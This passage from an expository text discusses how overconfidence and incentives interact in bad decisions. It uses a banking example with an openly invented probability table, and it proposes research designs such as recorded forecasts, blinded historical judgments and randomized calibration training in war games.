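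The economist Roland Bénabou has modelled how such beliefs can spread through an organization. In his model, people who ignore bad news can enjoy looking forward to a better future, but they make worse decisions. Suppose a bank's traders ignore signs that their investments are dangerous, which makes the eventual losses larger. A colleague who faces the facts now has more to dread. If she cannot prevent the losses alone, she may find it easier to ignore the signs too. A whole department can become sincerely overconfident in this way, although the same people might have judged the investments sensibly elsewhere.

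There is often no single answer to how much of a disaster was due to incentives and how much to overconfidence. As an example, the table gives invented probabilities that a banker makes a disastrous investment.

| | Accurate belief | Overconfident belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 10% | 30% |
| Large bonus | 40% | 90% |

The bonus and the overconfident belief together raise the chance from 10% to 90%, an increase of 80 points. If we add the belief first, it accounts for 20 of those points and the bonus for 60. If we add the bonus first, it accounts for 30 and the belief for 50. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because a bonus does more harm when the banker is overconfident.

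If the bonus also caused the overconfidence, then removing the bonus would prevent the whole increase. A convincing warning about house prices would prevent 50 points of it. Asking what a particular change would have achieved is therefore more useful than dividing the blame into shares. A regulator deciding whether to limit bonuses needs to know how much limiting them would change both beliefs and choices, while a risk manager who cannot change anyone's pay needs to know whether a better forecast would be enough.

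Researchers can sometimes partly separate overconfidence from incentives by comparing people who had similar information but different incentives. The study of Wall Street managers' own homes came close to this comparison. If people with nothing to gain are just as optimistic, incentives probably did not create the optimism. If they are less optimistic, incentives may have created some of it, although optimists may also choose jobs that reward optimism.

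### Research designs that do better

The simplest improvement is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A government could require its advisers to write down the probability that a policy will succeed, what they mean by success and when they expect it. After a few hundred forecasts, researchers could measure the advisers' calibration without relying on memoirs. The advisers would have to know that admitting doubt would not hurt their careers, or they would write down what their superiors wanted to hear.

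For past decisions, researchers can choose cases by the situation leaders faced, regardless of the outcome. They could study every crisis in which a government seriously considered war, including those that ended peacefully. Dominic Johnson partly did this by comparing two wars with two peaceful crises, but four cases are far too few. Suppose leaders were overconfident in 80% of disasters and 60% of successes. Researchers would need about 80 disasters and 80 successes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

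Researchers could also hide the outcome from anyone judging the evidence. One team would collect the documents that leaders had at the time and remove names, places and anything written later. Other historians would then estimate the chance of success without knowing which case it was. They would recognize Pearl Harbor however carefully the team disguised it, so the method would work best for obscure crises. For famous ones, researchers could at least ask historians to list the strongest reasons for expecting success, which might help them see the decision as leaders saw it at the time.

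None of these methods fully shows whether overconfidence causes bad decisions, because confident leaders may differ from others in many ways. To test this, researchers need to change people's confidence and see how their decisions change. Friedman found that officials gave less extreme answers after reading about overconfidence for about two minutes. Researchers could give this training to a randomly chosen half of the players in a war game and count how often each half attacked. If the trained players became better calibrated but attacked just as often, overconfidence would be a poor explanation for the attacks in that game.
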